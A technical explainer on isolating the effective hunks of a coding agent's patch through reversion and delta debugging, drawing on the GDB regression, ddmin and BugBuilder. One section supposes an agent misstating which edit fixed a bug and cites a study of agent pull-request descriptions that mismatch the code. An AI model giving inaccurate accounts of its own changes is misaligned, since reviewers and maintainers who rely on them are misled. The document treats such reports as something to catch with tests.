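# Finding which part of a patch fixes the failure: reverting hunks, delta debugging, and the agent's own diagnosis

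## Patches, hunks and the test for whether an edit matters

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works on a software project by itself. It searches the code, edits files, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding et al., 2025) calls the ordered sequence of these actions a trajectory. At the end, the agent submits a patch, which is the full set of edits that turns the faulty program into the agent's version. The agent usually includes a short message with its diagnosis, which explains what caused the bug and which change fixes it.

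A patch often changes several places at once, and some of those changes may have little to do with the bug. An agent can try one idea, leave it in the code, try a second idea that works, and also rename a variable, so that the patch contains all three changes. To find which part fixes the failure, someone has to run an ablation, which means removing part of the patch and rerunning the tests to see whether the failure comes back.

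### What a patch contains

GNU Diffutils' *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for the standard tools, describes the diff program as subtracting one file from another and the patch program as adding the difference back. Diff looks for runs of lines that both files share, and the groups of differing lines between those runs are called hunks. A patch file has a header for each changed file, followed by that file's hunks, with a plus sign before each added line and a minus sign before each deleted one.

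Hunk boundaries depend on which lines diff matches and how much context it shows. The manual gives the example of a file with the lines a, b, c and a second file with the same lines in reverse order. If diff treats c as the common line, one hunk deletes a and b above it and another inserts b and a below it. If diff treats b as the common line, the hunks are two one-line replacements. Plain diff output shows only the lines that differ, but other formats also show the surrounding lines, by default up to three on each side of a change. In another of the manual's examples, this context merges two neighbouring hunks into one.

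Reverting hunks requires a rule for what counts as one hunk. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, reverted blocks one at a time in thousands of agent patches. They count each contiguous block of changed lines as one unit, merge two blocks if at most one unchanged line separates them, and treat a new or deleted file as a single unit. Here, "hunk" means one of these units. Reverting a hunk undoes all of its changes, so if one line of a ten-line hunk fixes the bug and the other nine do nothing, the test counts all ten as needed.

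Patches with several hunks are common, and human developers write them too. In *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025) examined the 835 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of reproducible bugs from open-source Java projects. Developers had fixed 372 of them (44.6%) with more than one hunk, and 117 of those fixes had four or more.

### How tests grade the whole patch

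The usual way to grade an agent's patch comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each task consists of a written issue and a snapshot of the code from before the developers resolved it. The developers' solution came with tests, which the benchmark's builders ran before and after applying the solution. Tests that failed before and passed after are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that the patch has not broken something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

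The grading script installs a clean copy of the faulty program, adds the developers' tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. A check like this, which accepts or rejects a version of a program, is called an oracle.

The result is a single yes or no for the whole patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a patch that breaks other features and an attempt with no valid patch all get the same failing mark. Likewise, a patch with four hunks passes whether all four are essential or only one is. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) adds that a passing patch can still carry duplicated logic or unnecessary complexity, because the tests capture only the behaviour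 they exercise.

To learn whether a changed line affects the test result, you have to remove it and rerun the tests. Measuring which lines the tests run is not enough. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a tool that writes fail-to-pass tests for proposed changes and then lists which of the changed lines those tests executed, a measure known as patch coverage. Patch coverage is useful for finding code that no test touches, but it also counts a logging statement on the tested path as covered, even though the test would pass without it.

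### Two experiments

Let P be the set of all hunks in a patch, and let O(X) be 1 if the oracle accepts the faulty program with only the hunks in X applied, and 0 if it rejects it. A patch is worth taking apart only if the original program fails, so O(∅) = 0, and the full patch passes, so O(P) = 1. It helps to rerun the full patch alongside the ablations to confirm that it passes. Goel and colleagues do this and discard any case where this control run fails, because a flaky test or a broken environment would otherwise look like evidence about a hunk.

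The first experiment starts from the full patch and reverts one hunk h, restoring the original lines there. The hunk is needed if the tests then fail, so that O(P − {h}) = 0, and unneeded if they still pass.

The second experiment starts with the faulty program and applies only a subset X of the hunks, perhaps only one. If the tests pass, so that O(X) = 1, then X is a sufficient set.

An edit can be needed without being sufficient, as when a fix takes two edits that only work together. If two hunks each repair the bug independently, either one is sufficient, so neither is needed.

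### The parse_date example

Goel and colleagues illustrate the first experiment with a small made-up example. The function parse_date turns text into a date. A user reports that calling it on an empty string raises an error, but it should return None, Python's value for "nothing here". The task's test makes the same call and checks that the result is None. The developers' fix adds two lines.

The agent takes a longer route. It explores the code, reproduces the error, and then at its third step adds a type guard, a check on what kind of value the function has received. At the fourth step it adds a debug log. The actual fix arrives at the fifth step, and a final pass renames a local variable. The agent deletes its reproduction script at the end, so the script leaves no trace in the patch. Four hunks remain, and reverting them one at a time gives these results:

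| Hunk | Content | Step that wrote it | Test with this hunk reverted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | Type guard | 3 | Passes | Unneeded |
| u2 | The fix | 5 | Fails | Needed |
| u3 | Renamed local variable | 6 | Passes | Unneeded |
| u4 | Debug log | 4 | Passes | Unneeded |

One hunk in four is needed. Goel and colleagues call this fraction the patch's necessity precision, here 1/4. (The example is tidier than life: in the real patches they studied, guards and logs left over from debugging were rare.)

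These four runs do not show that u2 is sufficient, because each run removed one hunk and kept the other three. A fifth run, with u2 alone applied to the faulty program, is needed to find out whether the other three hunks can all be removed at once. It would be surprising if they couldn't be in this case, but in a larger patch they might not be.

A hunk is also "unneeded" only with respect to one test. Here, the test calls parse_date only with an empty string. If another part of the program calls it with a number, the type guard may be useful there, but removing the guard would not make this test fail. For this reason, Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded hunks as an upper bound on the true excess.

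### When a variant does not run

Every variant in the parse_date example runs and gives a clear pass or fail, but variants of a real patch may not. If one hunk renames a function and another updates its callers, reverting only one leaves a program that crashes or does not compile. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* therefore uses three test outcomes: the test passes, the test reproduces the original failure, or the outcome is unresolved, meaning anything else.

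How to count unresolved outcomes is a judgement call. Goel and colleagues count a hunk as needed if the program no longer parses without it. This is reasonable for finding code that can be safely deleted, but less reliable for identifying which hunk fixes the bug. An import statement, for example, may count as needed because the program crashes without it, even though a different hunk fixes the bug.

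Applying a single hunk alone runs into this trouble more often, because the program is then missing most of the patch instead of one piece. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) gives some indication of how often partial patches break. It compares five ways of splitting 131 agent patches into a series of smaller commits. With every method, the pieces added up to the original patch at least 96.2% of the time, but the states in between were much less reliable. Among the tests that passed at the end, the older methods made between 16.4% and 32.4% go from passing to failing somewhere along the way. A new method designed to keep every step runnable reduced this to 1.7%. This suggests that much of the breakage comes from where the patch is cut, so a failed run with a single hunk is poor evidence that the hunk has nothing to do with the fix.

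### 1-minimal and smallest

A patch is 1-minimal if it passes the tests but removing any single hunk makes them fail. In the notation above, a set X is 1-minimal if O(X) = 1 and O(X − {h}) = 0 for every hunk h in X. One way to get such a patch is to remove unneeded hunks one at a time, rerunning the tests each time, until no single hunk can be removed without a failure. The term comes from Zeller, who wanted to shrink an input that crashes a program while preserving the crash, rather than shrink a patch while preserving the pass.

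A 1-minimal patch is not necessarily the smallest one. Suppose an agent adds a required argument to a function in one hunk and supplies that argument at the call site in another, and neither change affects the bug. Removing either hunk alone breaks the program, so checking one hunk at a time counts both as needed, even though they could be removed together without harm.

The main reason to settle for 1-minimality, the weaker property, is that it takes fewer test runs. Checking that a patch of n hunks is 1-minimal takes n runs. Finding the smallest sufficient subset may take 2^n − 2 runs, one for every combination except the empty set and the full patch, whose outcomes are already known. For parse_date that is 14 runs against 4, which is manageable. For a patch with 20 hunks it is 1,048,574 runs against 20, and at a minute per run the longer job takes about two years. Delta debugging, an algorithm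 for choosing which subsets to test, reaches a 1-minimal result without trying every subset.

The smallest subset of an agent's hunks that fixes the failure may still be larger than the smallest possible patch. An agent might fix a bug by rewriting fifty lines in one block where a developer would change three. That patch is 1-minimal because it has only one hunk, even though it is much larger than necessary.

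### The needed hunk and the named hunk

Ablation identifies the hunks that the tests depend on. We can then check whether they match the hunk that the agent presents as the fix in its diagnosis.

An agent's explanation of its fix might be wrong, even when the patch passes. Suppose the agent had submitted the parse_date patch with a note that the crash came from a missing type check, which the new guard supplies. The note is wrong, because an empty string is still a string and a guard that checks for strings would let it through. But the patch passes, the guard is in the code, and the explanation sounds plausible. Reverting the guard and running the test once would expose the mistake.

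A wrong explanation matters little if the patch works and the team merges it whole and never thinks about it again, but it can cause trouble when someone acts on it. A reviewer who wants a smaller change may keep the guard and ask the agent to drop the rest. A maintainer may copy only the guard into an older release. Someone hunting for the same bug elsewhere in the project will look for missing type checks and overlook functions that mishandle empty strings. And anyone who takes the diagnosis as a sign that the agent understood the problem will trust its next patch more than they should.

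Reviewers rely on what agents write about their changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes, each with a written description) from five coding agents. They call the descriptions the main channel between agents and human reviewers. They flagged 406 requests (1.7%) because the description badly mismatched the code. Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of the gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the flagged requests, and only 3.4% of those were accepted. The association still held after the researchers controlled for the agent, the size of the change and the type of task. The data are observational, so they do not show that the bad descriptions caused the rejections.

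The 1.7% figure is too crude a measure to show that diagnoses are correct. Gong and colleagues score a description on whether its length suits the size of the change, whether the agent edited the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether its wording fits the type of task. A note that wrongly credits the type guard in parse_date could do well on all three. Catching that error requires comparing the named hunk with the result of an ablation, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a collection of agent patches. There is separate evidence on which hunks in a patch the tests need and on how far agents' accounts of their own edits can be trusted.

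## The GDB regression of 1999 and the delta debugging algorithm

Long before coding agents existed, programmers had to work out which of many edits mattered. Usually they were dealing with a regression, where a program worked in one version and failed in the next, and they needed to find the edits that broke it. Zeller, in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999), presented an algorithm that does this by running tests. He called the approach delta debugging, after the deltas (differences) between the two versions. With a small adjustment, the algorithm can look for edits that repair a program instead of edits that break it.

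### The GDB failure

GDB is the GNU project's debugger, which programmers control by typing commands. DDD is a graphical front end that sends those commands for them. When GDB went from version 4.16 to 4.17, arguments entered in DDD stopped reaching the program being debugged. The GDB developers had changed 178,000 lines between the two releases.

A change to a single line of text caused the failure. GDB's "show args" command prints the current arguments at the end of a short sentence. The new version changed the start of that sentence from "Arguments to give program" to "Argument list to give program". DDD got the arguments by parsing the sentence, and it could not parse the new wording. Zeller reversed the change and DDD worked again.

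Someone reading the diff would be unlikely to suspect this edit, because it only changes a help message and did no harm to GDB itself. They would look first at the code that passes arguments. Testing could still find the edit, because the result of a test run does not depend on how plausible an edit looks.

But testing the edits one at a time was impractical. Zeller's tool, WYNOT (for "Worked Yesterday, NOt Today"), split the 178,000 lines into 8,721 changes with at least two unchanged lines between neighbours, so each is roughly a hunk in the sense used here. Rebuilding GDB after a change took 370 seconds on average, so 8,721 tests would have taken 37 days, and they would have found nothing if it took two changes together to cause the failure.

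A simpler method already existed. Ness and Ngo, at Cray Research, took the ordered changes from a project's version history and applied them one at a time until the test failed. (Git's bisect command does a similar job faster by repeatedly testing the version halfway between a good one and a bad one.) Their method works well with an ordered history of small changes, but Zeller had only the two GDB releases. An agent's patch poses much the same problem, because its hunks arrive together with no record of their order.

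### Configurations and outcomes

Let C = {Δ1, …, Δn} be the set of all changes between the old version and the new one. Zeller calls any subset c of C, applied to the old version, a configuration. The empty set gives the old version, or baseline, and C gives the new version. A function test(c) builds the program from c, runs the test and returns pass, fail (the original failure occurred) or unresolved. We know at the start that test(∅) = pass and test(C) = fail. The goal is to find a minimal failure-inducing set, which is a set of changes that produces the failure but has no smaller subset that does.

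If combinations of n changes could produce arbitrary test results, we would have to test all 2^n combinations. Results from real programs are usually more regular, and Zeller defines three properties that allow a faster search.

Monotony means that once a configuration fails, adding more changes never makes the test pass again. Formally, if test(c) = fail, then test(c′) ≠ pass for every c′ that contains c. The search mostly uses the contrapositive. If a configuration passes, none of its subsets can fail, so they don't need to be tested.

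Unambiguity means the failure has only one source. If configurations c1 and c2 both fail, the changes they share must not pass. Two unrelated changes that each cause the failure violate this, because they share only the empty configuration, which passes.

Consistency means that every configuration gives a clear result, so test(c) is never unresolved. Real code violates this property more often than the other two.

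### Searching by halves

The basic algorithm, dd, assumes all three properties. It searches a set c while keeping another set r applied, and it starts with c = C and r = ∅:

```
dd(c, r):
    if c holds a single change: return c
    split c into two halves, c1 and c2
    if test(c1 ∪ r) = fail: return dd(c1, r)
    if test(c2 ∪ r) = fail: return dd(c2, r)
    return dd(c1, c2 ∪ r) ∪ dd(c2, c1 ∪ r)
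```

Suppose there are eight changes and change 7 alone causes the failure. The algorithm tests changes 1 to 4, which pass, and then 5 to 8, which fail. It splits the failing half and tests 5 and 6, which pass, and then 7 and 8, which fail. A fifth test, with change 7 alone, fails and ends the search. This is a binary search, so the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of changes.

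The last line of the algorithm deals with what Zeller calls interference. If both halves pass but the whole fails, the failure must need something from each half. The algorithm then searches each half in turn with the other half fully applied. Here is Zeller's trace for a failure that occurs only when changes 3 and 6 are both present:

| Step | Part under search | Kept applied | Outcome | Conclusion |
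|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nothing | Pass | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Nothing | Pass | Interference |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 5 to 8 | Pass | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 5 to 8 | Fail | |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 8 | Fail | 3 found |
| 6 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 | Fail | |
| 7 | 5 | 1 to 4 | Pass | 6 found |

The trace stops one test early. After step 7, the failure could still require both changes 5 and 6. The algorithm as defined would run an eighth test, with changes 1 to 4 and change 6, to rule that out.

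Interference slows the search, but not prohibitively. In the worst case, where the failure requires all eight changes, dd runs 14 tests, fewer than two per change.

The assumptions may not hold. If two separate changes each cause the failure, dd returns one of them, and the programmer can undo it and run the search again to find the other. If a later change masks the failure that an earlier one causes, the complete set still fails, so another change must also cause the failure, and dd can find that one. But if there is also interference in either case, the set that dd returns may include changes unrelated to the failure.

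### Combinations that do not build

Inconsistent combinations of changes, which don't produce a program that can be tested, require a different algorithm. A random half of several thousand changes will almost certainly not build or run, and some of the changes may not apply because they depend on earlier changes that are missing.

Zeller's extended algorithm, dd+, relies on the fact that two configurations certainly work as programs: the old version and the new one. Adding only a few changes to the old version is less likely to break the build than adding half of them, and so is removing only a few from the new version. So dd+ can split the changes into more than two parts, and it tests each part both ways, alone and with everything except that part. It then chooses among four moves:

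- If a part fails, it searches inside that part.
- If a part passes and the rest passes too, the failure needs something from both, and it searches both as dd does.
- If a part is unresolved but the rest passes, it searches the part and keeps the rest applied, because the program is known to build that way.
- If none of these applies, it doubles the number of parts and tries again.

In Zeller's example of eight changes, change 8 causes the failure, and changes 2, 3 and 7 only build when all three are present. The dd+ algorithm first tests each half of the changes, but neither half builds, so both tests are unresolved. It then tests the changes in pairs. Changes 5 and 6 pass together, and the other three pairs are unresolved. Without 5 and 6, the program still builds and fails, so they are harmless. The algorithm leaves them applied and tests the other six changes one by one. Changes 1 and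 4 pass, 2, 3 and 7 are unresolved, and 8 fails. The search takes 16 tests, of which 11 are unresolved.

The result of dd+ is guaranteed to be minimal only if the changes are "safe", meaning that adding them to the old version or removing them from the new one never breaks the program. Otherwise, it may contain extra changes. Zeller notes that avoiding this would require testing all 2^n combinations, because a single working combination could be anywhere among the broken ones.

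### Grouping changes, and what the searches cost

Most of those 11 unresolved tests were avoidable. If we had known that changes 2, 3 and 7 belong together, we could have predicted their outcomes without running them, and only five tests would have remained. Zeller suggests several signs that changes are related: the same date, the same file or directory, a shared variable or function name, or a place in the same function. Keeping related changes in the same part for as long as possible makes each configuration more likely to build.

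Zeller tried this on two real regressions. The smaller one was in DDD itself. Version 3.1.2 crashed when a user started it with the name of a nonexistent file, whereas version 3.1.1 had printed an error message. The project's archive listed 116 logical changes, which WYNOT split into 344 textual ones. The search traced the crash to a line that used an uninitialised pointer. It took 31 tests with the changes in random order, and 12 when Zeller grouped them by date and specified that each change depended on all earlier ones.

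No dates were available for the GDB changes. In the random run, most of the first 457 tests were unresolved, and the parts kept shrinking until each held only 36 changes. Test 458 failed, and the remaining 12 tests narrowed those 36 changes to the help string. Zeller then grouped the changes by directory, by file and by shared identifiers. He also made the tool recover from broken builds by searching the compiler's error messages for names, adding every change that mentioned those names, and trying again. After nine tests the search had narrowed to one directory, with 2,547 changes left, and it ended on the same line as the random run.

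A year later, Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, added grouping by function, and the count fell again:

| Regression | Changes | Grouping | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | 344 | None | 31 | Not given |
| DDD | 344 | Date, in order | 12 | 58 minutes |
| GDB | 8,721 | None | 470 | 48 hours |
| GDB | 8,721 | Directory, file, identifier | 289 | 20 hours |
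| GDB | 8,721 | Function as well | 97 | About 4 hours |

(The last time comes from a faster computer, so the test counts are the fairer comparison.)

Finding a single responsible change among 8,721 would have taken about 26 tests if every GDB test had given a clear result. The random run needed another 444, essentially because of broken builds. With only two regressions, each caused by a single change, these figures give little indication of how many tests it takes to find a combination of changes in real code. But the lesson about grouping applies directly to patches that have a renamed function and its callers in separate hunks.

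### Turning the search round

To search for a fix, we swap the two outcomes, so the baseline fails and the full patch passes. We then look for a small set of hunks that is sufficient to make the program pass. Broken builds no longer need a separate outcome, because the oracle rejects any program that does not build.

Zeller had already inverted a test in this way in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, though with compiler options instead of edits. A small C program crashed GCC, the GNU compiler, when optimisation was on. GCC had 31 options for adjusting the optimisation, and turning them all on prevented the crash. Zeller searched for the option responsible and found -ffast-math after seven tests. That option can change what the compiled program computes, so it was a poor workaround. Zeller took it off the list, searched again, and found -fforce-addr after another seven tests. GCC still crashed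 with the remaining 29 options turned on.

So each of the two options was sufficient on its own, but the first search did not reveal the second. A search over hunks can miss a second fix in the same way. The example also shows that a change can make the failure go away without being a good fix.

Automatic program repair used the inverted search long before language models wrote patches, and researchers have since run it on agents' hunks for Linux kernel bugs. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system that deletes, inserts and swaps statements at random, keeping the more successful variants until one passes every test. Their example is a function for the greatest common divisor that prints the right answer when its first argument is zero but then loops forever. The first variant to pass inserted two lines after the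 print statement, one that exits the program and then one that subtracts b from a. The subtraction never runs because the program has already exited, and minimising the patch removes it.

*GenProg* (Le Goues et al., 2012) reports that the first repair that passes typically contains at least ten times as many changes as necessary, which makes it hard to check by eye. The system therefore runs delta debugging on every successful repair. It represents the edits as operations on the program's syntax tree instead of lines of text, so any subset of them gives a program that parses. This prevents a large class of broken builds, though not all of them.

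The inverted search also depends on having both kinds of test. In the divisor example, a function that just prints its second argument and exits passes gcd(0, 55), the test that originally failed. A second test, gcd(1071, 1029), rejects this function because the correct answer is 21. If an oracle contains only the fail-to-pass tests, the search can discard any hunk that keeps the rest of the program working. Passing both kinds of test still doesn't guarantee a good patch. GenProg's repair for an integer overflow in PHP completely disabled the replacement of single characters in strings, and the three tests of normal behaviour still passed.

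### ddmin

For minimising a patch, the algorithm to use is ddmin. Cleve and Zeller recommend it as a general replacement for dd+, which does not guarantee a 1-minimal result. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, developed it to shrink inputs that crash a program. In one of their cases, it took 57 tests to cut an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser down to one line. Written for a patch P, where O(∅) = 0 and O(P) = 1, it looks like this:

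```
ddmin(P):
    X = P
    n = 2
    repeat:
        if X holds a single hunk: return X
        split X into n parts X1, …, Xn of similar size
        if O(Xi) = 1 for some part Xi:
            X = Xi
            n = 2
        else if O(X − Xi) = 1 for some part Xi:
            X = X − Xi
            n = max(n − 1, 2)
        else if n < |X|:
            n = min(2n, |X|)
        else:
            return X
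```

The algorithm first tries keeping only one part. If no part passes alone, it tries dropping one part and keeping the rest. If that fails too, it splits the parts into smaller ones. On the parse_date patch, with its type guard, fix, renamed variable and debug log, this would take three runs, assuming the fix works alone. The guard and the fix together pass, the guard alone fails, and the fix alone passes. One-at-a-time reverting took four runs and did not show whether the fix was sufficient.

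Zeller and Hildebrandt's trace has eight changes, of which 1, 7 and 8 are necessary together. If the changes are parts of a fix, the algorithm first tests each half and then each of the four pairs, and the test fails every time. It then drops 3 and 4 from the full set, and the test still passes. It drops 5 and 6 with the same result, then moves to single changes and drops 2. Removing any of the remaining three makes the test fail, so it stops. Zeller and Hildebrandt count 19 different tests, but two of those repeat earlier ones, so a tool that stores its results needs only 17.

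The answer is 1-minimal because of how the algorithm ends. With more than one hunk left, it returns X only when every part is a single hunk and no X − Xi passes, which is the definition of 1-minimal. With one hunk left, removing it gives the faulty program, which fails by assumption. The argument does not require monotony, unambiguity or consistency. Without these properties, the search may be slow or return one of several possible answers, but removing any single hunk from the answer will still make the program no longer pass.

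In the worst case, ddmin takes n² + 3n tests for n hunks. If nothing passes until the parts are single hunks, the rounds of splitting take up to 4n tests. If the algorithm can then remove only one hunk per round, and always finds it last, the removals take another n² − n. For 20 hunks that is 460 tests, or about eight hours at a minute each, while trying every subset would take about two years. In the best case, where one hunk is the fix and every set containing it passes, ddmin takes at most 2 log₂ n tests.

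ddmin may be unnecessary for a small patch. In the example with changes 1, 7 and 8, ddmin takes 17 tests. Trying to drop each change in turn and keeping every successful removal takes nine, including one to recheck change 1 at the end, and gives the same guarantee. ddmin is more useful when there are many hunks and most are irrelevant, because it can then discard large parts at once. A single pass over the GDB changes, one at a time, would have taken 8,721 tests.

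The answer also depends on how strict the oracle is. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to nroff, a program for formatting documents, and minimised a 1,000-character input that crashed it. Two characters were enough when any crash counted, but they triggered a different bug from the original input. The minimal input had 60 characters when the crash had to happen at the same place in the code, through the same chain of function calls. A loose oracle can similarly let the search shrink a patch to something that passes for a different reason than the original fix did.

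Another, faster search solves a narrower problem. It shrinks the set that works and also grows the set that does not, until it can bring the two no closer together. On the C program that crashed GCC, Zeller needed 59 tests for this, while ddmin had needed 731 to finish its reduction. For a patch, the result would ideally be one hunk that turns a failing program into a passing one when combined with a particular collection of other hunks. Those other hunks may be part of the fix too, so someone still has to look at them.

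### Skipping tests that will probably fail

If monotony holds, when a set of hunks does not fix the bug, no subset of it will, so ddmin can skip testing those subsets. Cleve and Zeller point out that this makes the worst case linear instead of quadratic, as long as no test is unresolved. Monotony holds for some programs and not for others, and we rarely know in advance whether it will.

Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, estimate how well monotony holds during the search. Their method keeps a score M that starts at zero. Each time a smaller candidate works, M goes down by one if a larger candidate containing it had already failed to work, which violates monotony, and up by one otherwise. The method skips a candidate's test with probability 1/(1 + e^(−M)) if a larger candidate containing it has already failed to work. That probability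 is 50% at the start, 73% after one success in line with monotony, and 95% after three.

They tested the method on 30 C programs, shrinking each one while preserving some property, such as a compiler crash. They compared it with two existing tools, CHISEL and ProbDD. CHISEL uses ddmin and learns which candidates to try first. ProbDD replaces ddmin with a search that estimates how likely each element is to be needed.

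| Compared with | Processing time | Tests run | Size of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHISEL | 59.2% less | 80.5% fewer | 6.7% smaller |
| ProbDD | 22.0% less | 13.0% more | 3.0% smaller |

The method does save time, but some of these numbers overstate its advantage. Nearly all of the 6.7% comes from six programs on which both tools hit the three-hour limit and the new method had got further. On 19 of the 30 programs, the results were the same size. Some of the skipped tests are also redundant. In Tao and Xue's small example, the method skips 16 of 28 tests, but 11 of those 16 exactly repeat earlier tests, and a table of past results would avoid them without using probabilities.

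Skipping can also miss candidates that would have worked. On one program, a bug in the Clang compiler, the method skipped four such candidates, and its result was 1.3% larger than CHISEL's. In one of the four cases, a larger candidate had failed only because it used a label that was no longer defined, and removing the code that used the label made the program compile again. The same problem will occur with hunks. A set that includes calls to a renamed function but not the renaming will not build, while a subset without those calls may build and fix the bug.

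There is no reason to expect the same percentages on agents' patches, since these programs had between about 4,000 and 212,000 tokens (words and symbols of code), while a patch may have only a handful of hunks. Tao and Xue's method runs more tests than ProbDD but finishes sooner because it spends less time per test. If each test means building a large project and running its test suite for several minutes, the number of tests matters more, which favours ProbDD. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) confirms that ProbDD is faster than ddmin but does not guarantee a 1-minimal result. Tao and Xue's method can also lose this guarantee, since the tests it skips may include the final single-element checks. For a patch, a quick way to restore it is to finish by reverting hunks one at a time, without skipping any tests, until no hunk can be removed.

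## Separating the bug fix from the rest of a developer's commit

Developers also mix unrelated edits into their fixes. A commit is a set of changes recorded together in a project's history, and one that fixes a bug may also rename a method, tidy a loop or add a feature. Herzig and Zeller called these "tangled changes" in 2013, and many researchers now call them "tangled commits". Anyone who builds a collection of bugs from such commits has to work out which edits fix the bug, which is the same problem as finding the working hunk in an agent's patch. Tangled commits also matter for agents because researchers use developers' patches as a baseline for judging agents' patches.

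### How much of the commit is the fix

*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) labels every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Four people judged each line, and a label counted if at least three agreed. The paper estimates that 17% to 32% of the changed lines fix the bug. Most of the others are in tests and documentation, which are easy to tell apart from the fix. In production code alone, the share that fixes the bug is 66% to 87%.

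Those ranges are wide partly because people found the lines hard to classify. For 14.3% of the lines in production code, no label got three votes, mostly because the labellers disagreed about whether a change belonged to the fix. Herbold and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kirinuki and colleagues, which found that what developers mix in with other changes is mostly logging, precondition checks and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The surplus hunks in the parse_date example were of the same kinds.

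Surplus edits can mislead people who treat the developer's patch as the correct answer. Yang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Ground Truth Really Accurate?*, describe Math 65, a bug in the Defects4J collection. The developers' patch has two hunks. One fixes the bug by changing a division to a multiplication, and the other only tidies the code by replacing a repeated calculation with a call to an existing method. An automatic repair tool produced a patch equivalent to the first edit, but a research group marked it as incorrect because it lacked the second. The builders of Defects4J had removed irrelevant changes from their patches by hand, but they missed this one.

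### BugBuilder

*Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents BugBuilder, a tool that automates separating the fix from the rest of a commit. BugBuilder takes the program just before and just after a bug-fixing commit, along with the tests for each version.

BugBuilder starts with the refactorings. It lists those in the commit using an existing tool, RefactoringMiner, and then applies them to the faulty program. This produces an intermediate version that has the new names and structure but still contains the bug. BugBuilder can reapply eight kinds of refactoring, including renaming a class and moving an expression into a new variable. These eight kinds made up 72% of the refactorings in the commits that Jiang and colleagues studied.

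The main example in the BugBuilder paper comes from Google's Closure Compiler, which was wrongly inlining a certain kind of method (replacing calls to it with its contents). The fix is a three-line if statement. In the same commit, the developers stored the result of a method call in a new variable called convention, which the if statement uses. Reverting hunks one at a time would keep the new variable in the patch, because the program doesn't compile without it. BugBuilder puts the variable into the intermediate version, which leaves only the if statement as the patch.

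The tool then lists the remaining differences between the intermediate version and the developers' final version. A whole line added or deleted counts as one change. Where only part of a line differs, each added or removed token counts separately. BugBuilder applies every possible subset of these changes to the intermediate version and rejects a subset if:

- the program does not compile;
- any test that passed before the commit now fails; or
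- the program still fails all of the bug-revealing tests, which are the tests in the new version that fail on the original faulty program.

Any subset that survives is a candidate patch. BugBuilder outputs a patch only if there is exactly one candidate.

This last rule is strict because the complete set of remaining changes gives the developers' final program, which will normally pass. If it is the only candidate, no smaller subset passes, so the tool has found the smallest sufficient set and not just a 1-minimal one. If a smaller subset also passes, the left-over changes might be an unrelated feature or a part of the fix that the tests don't check. The tests can't be used to distinguish the two, so BugBuilder outputs nothing. Jiang and colleagues wanted to build a bug collection without human checking, where a wrong patch does more harm than a missing one, and they could find more bugs by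 running the tool on more projects.

BugBuilder trims a patch by removing the refactorings it recognises. It uses tests only to decide whether to accept everything that remains.

The rule also rejects some clean fixes. In the patch for the bug Lang 52, two of the changed lines can be left out without changing the program's behavior, so several subsets pass and the tool gives no answer. The rule probably also rejects fixes with several separately tested parts, because a candidate has to pass only one bug-revealing test. Yang and colleagues mention the bug Chart 14, whose fix has four hunks, each exposed by a failing test. Any one of those hunks would probably qualify as a candidate by itself.

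### BugBuilder against the human experts

Jiang and colleagues tested BugBuilder on 809 commits from Defects4J, using the hand-cleaned patches as the reference. Of these, 379 commits (47%) contained changes that the experts had removed. The fixes accounted for 63% of the changed lines overall, but the share varied from 47% in one project to 96% in another.

BugBuilder produced 324 patches, of which 308 were identical to the experts' versions and 16 contained extra changes. Jiang and colleagues concluded that in 12 of the 16, the extra changes belonged to the fix and the experts had wrongly left them out. In the other four, BugBuilder had kept a refactoring it failed to detect. By this count, 320 of the 324 patches were correct, a precision of 99%, and the tool found a correct patch for 40% of the commits.

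Most of those successes involved no untangling. In 281 cases the commit contained only the fix, and BugBuilder confirmed that nothing smaller would pass. Another 27 came from setting refactorings aside. The tests were still useful, because accepting every commit with no detected refactoring would have given 617 patches, 217 of them with irrelevant changes, for a precision of 65%.

Time was the other main limit, because BugBuilder tries every subset. It reached the 40-minute limit on about 34% of the commits. Of the 119 commits that contained only a fix but for which it produced no patch, it timed out on 84.

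Jiang and colleagues describe BugBuilder as more accurate than the experts, since it produced four flawed patches and they produced 12. The comparison covers only the 324 commits for which BugBuilder gave an answer, while the experts had to handle every commit. It also depends on what counts as part of a fix, though some of the experts' omissions look like plain mistakes. In one commit, the developers repaired the same fault in five similar methods, but the Defects4J patch includes only the first repair. Such a mistake is easy to overlook because Defects4J applies its patches to a version that already contains every change its builders considered irrelevant, including the other four repairs.

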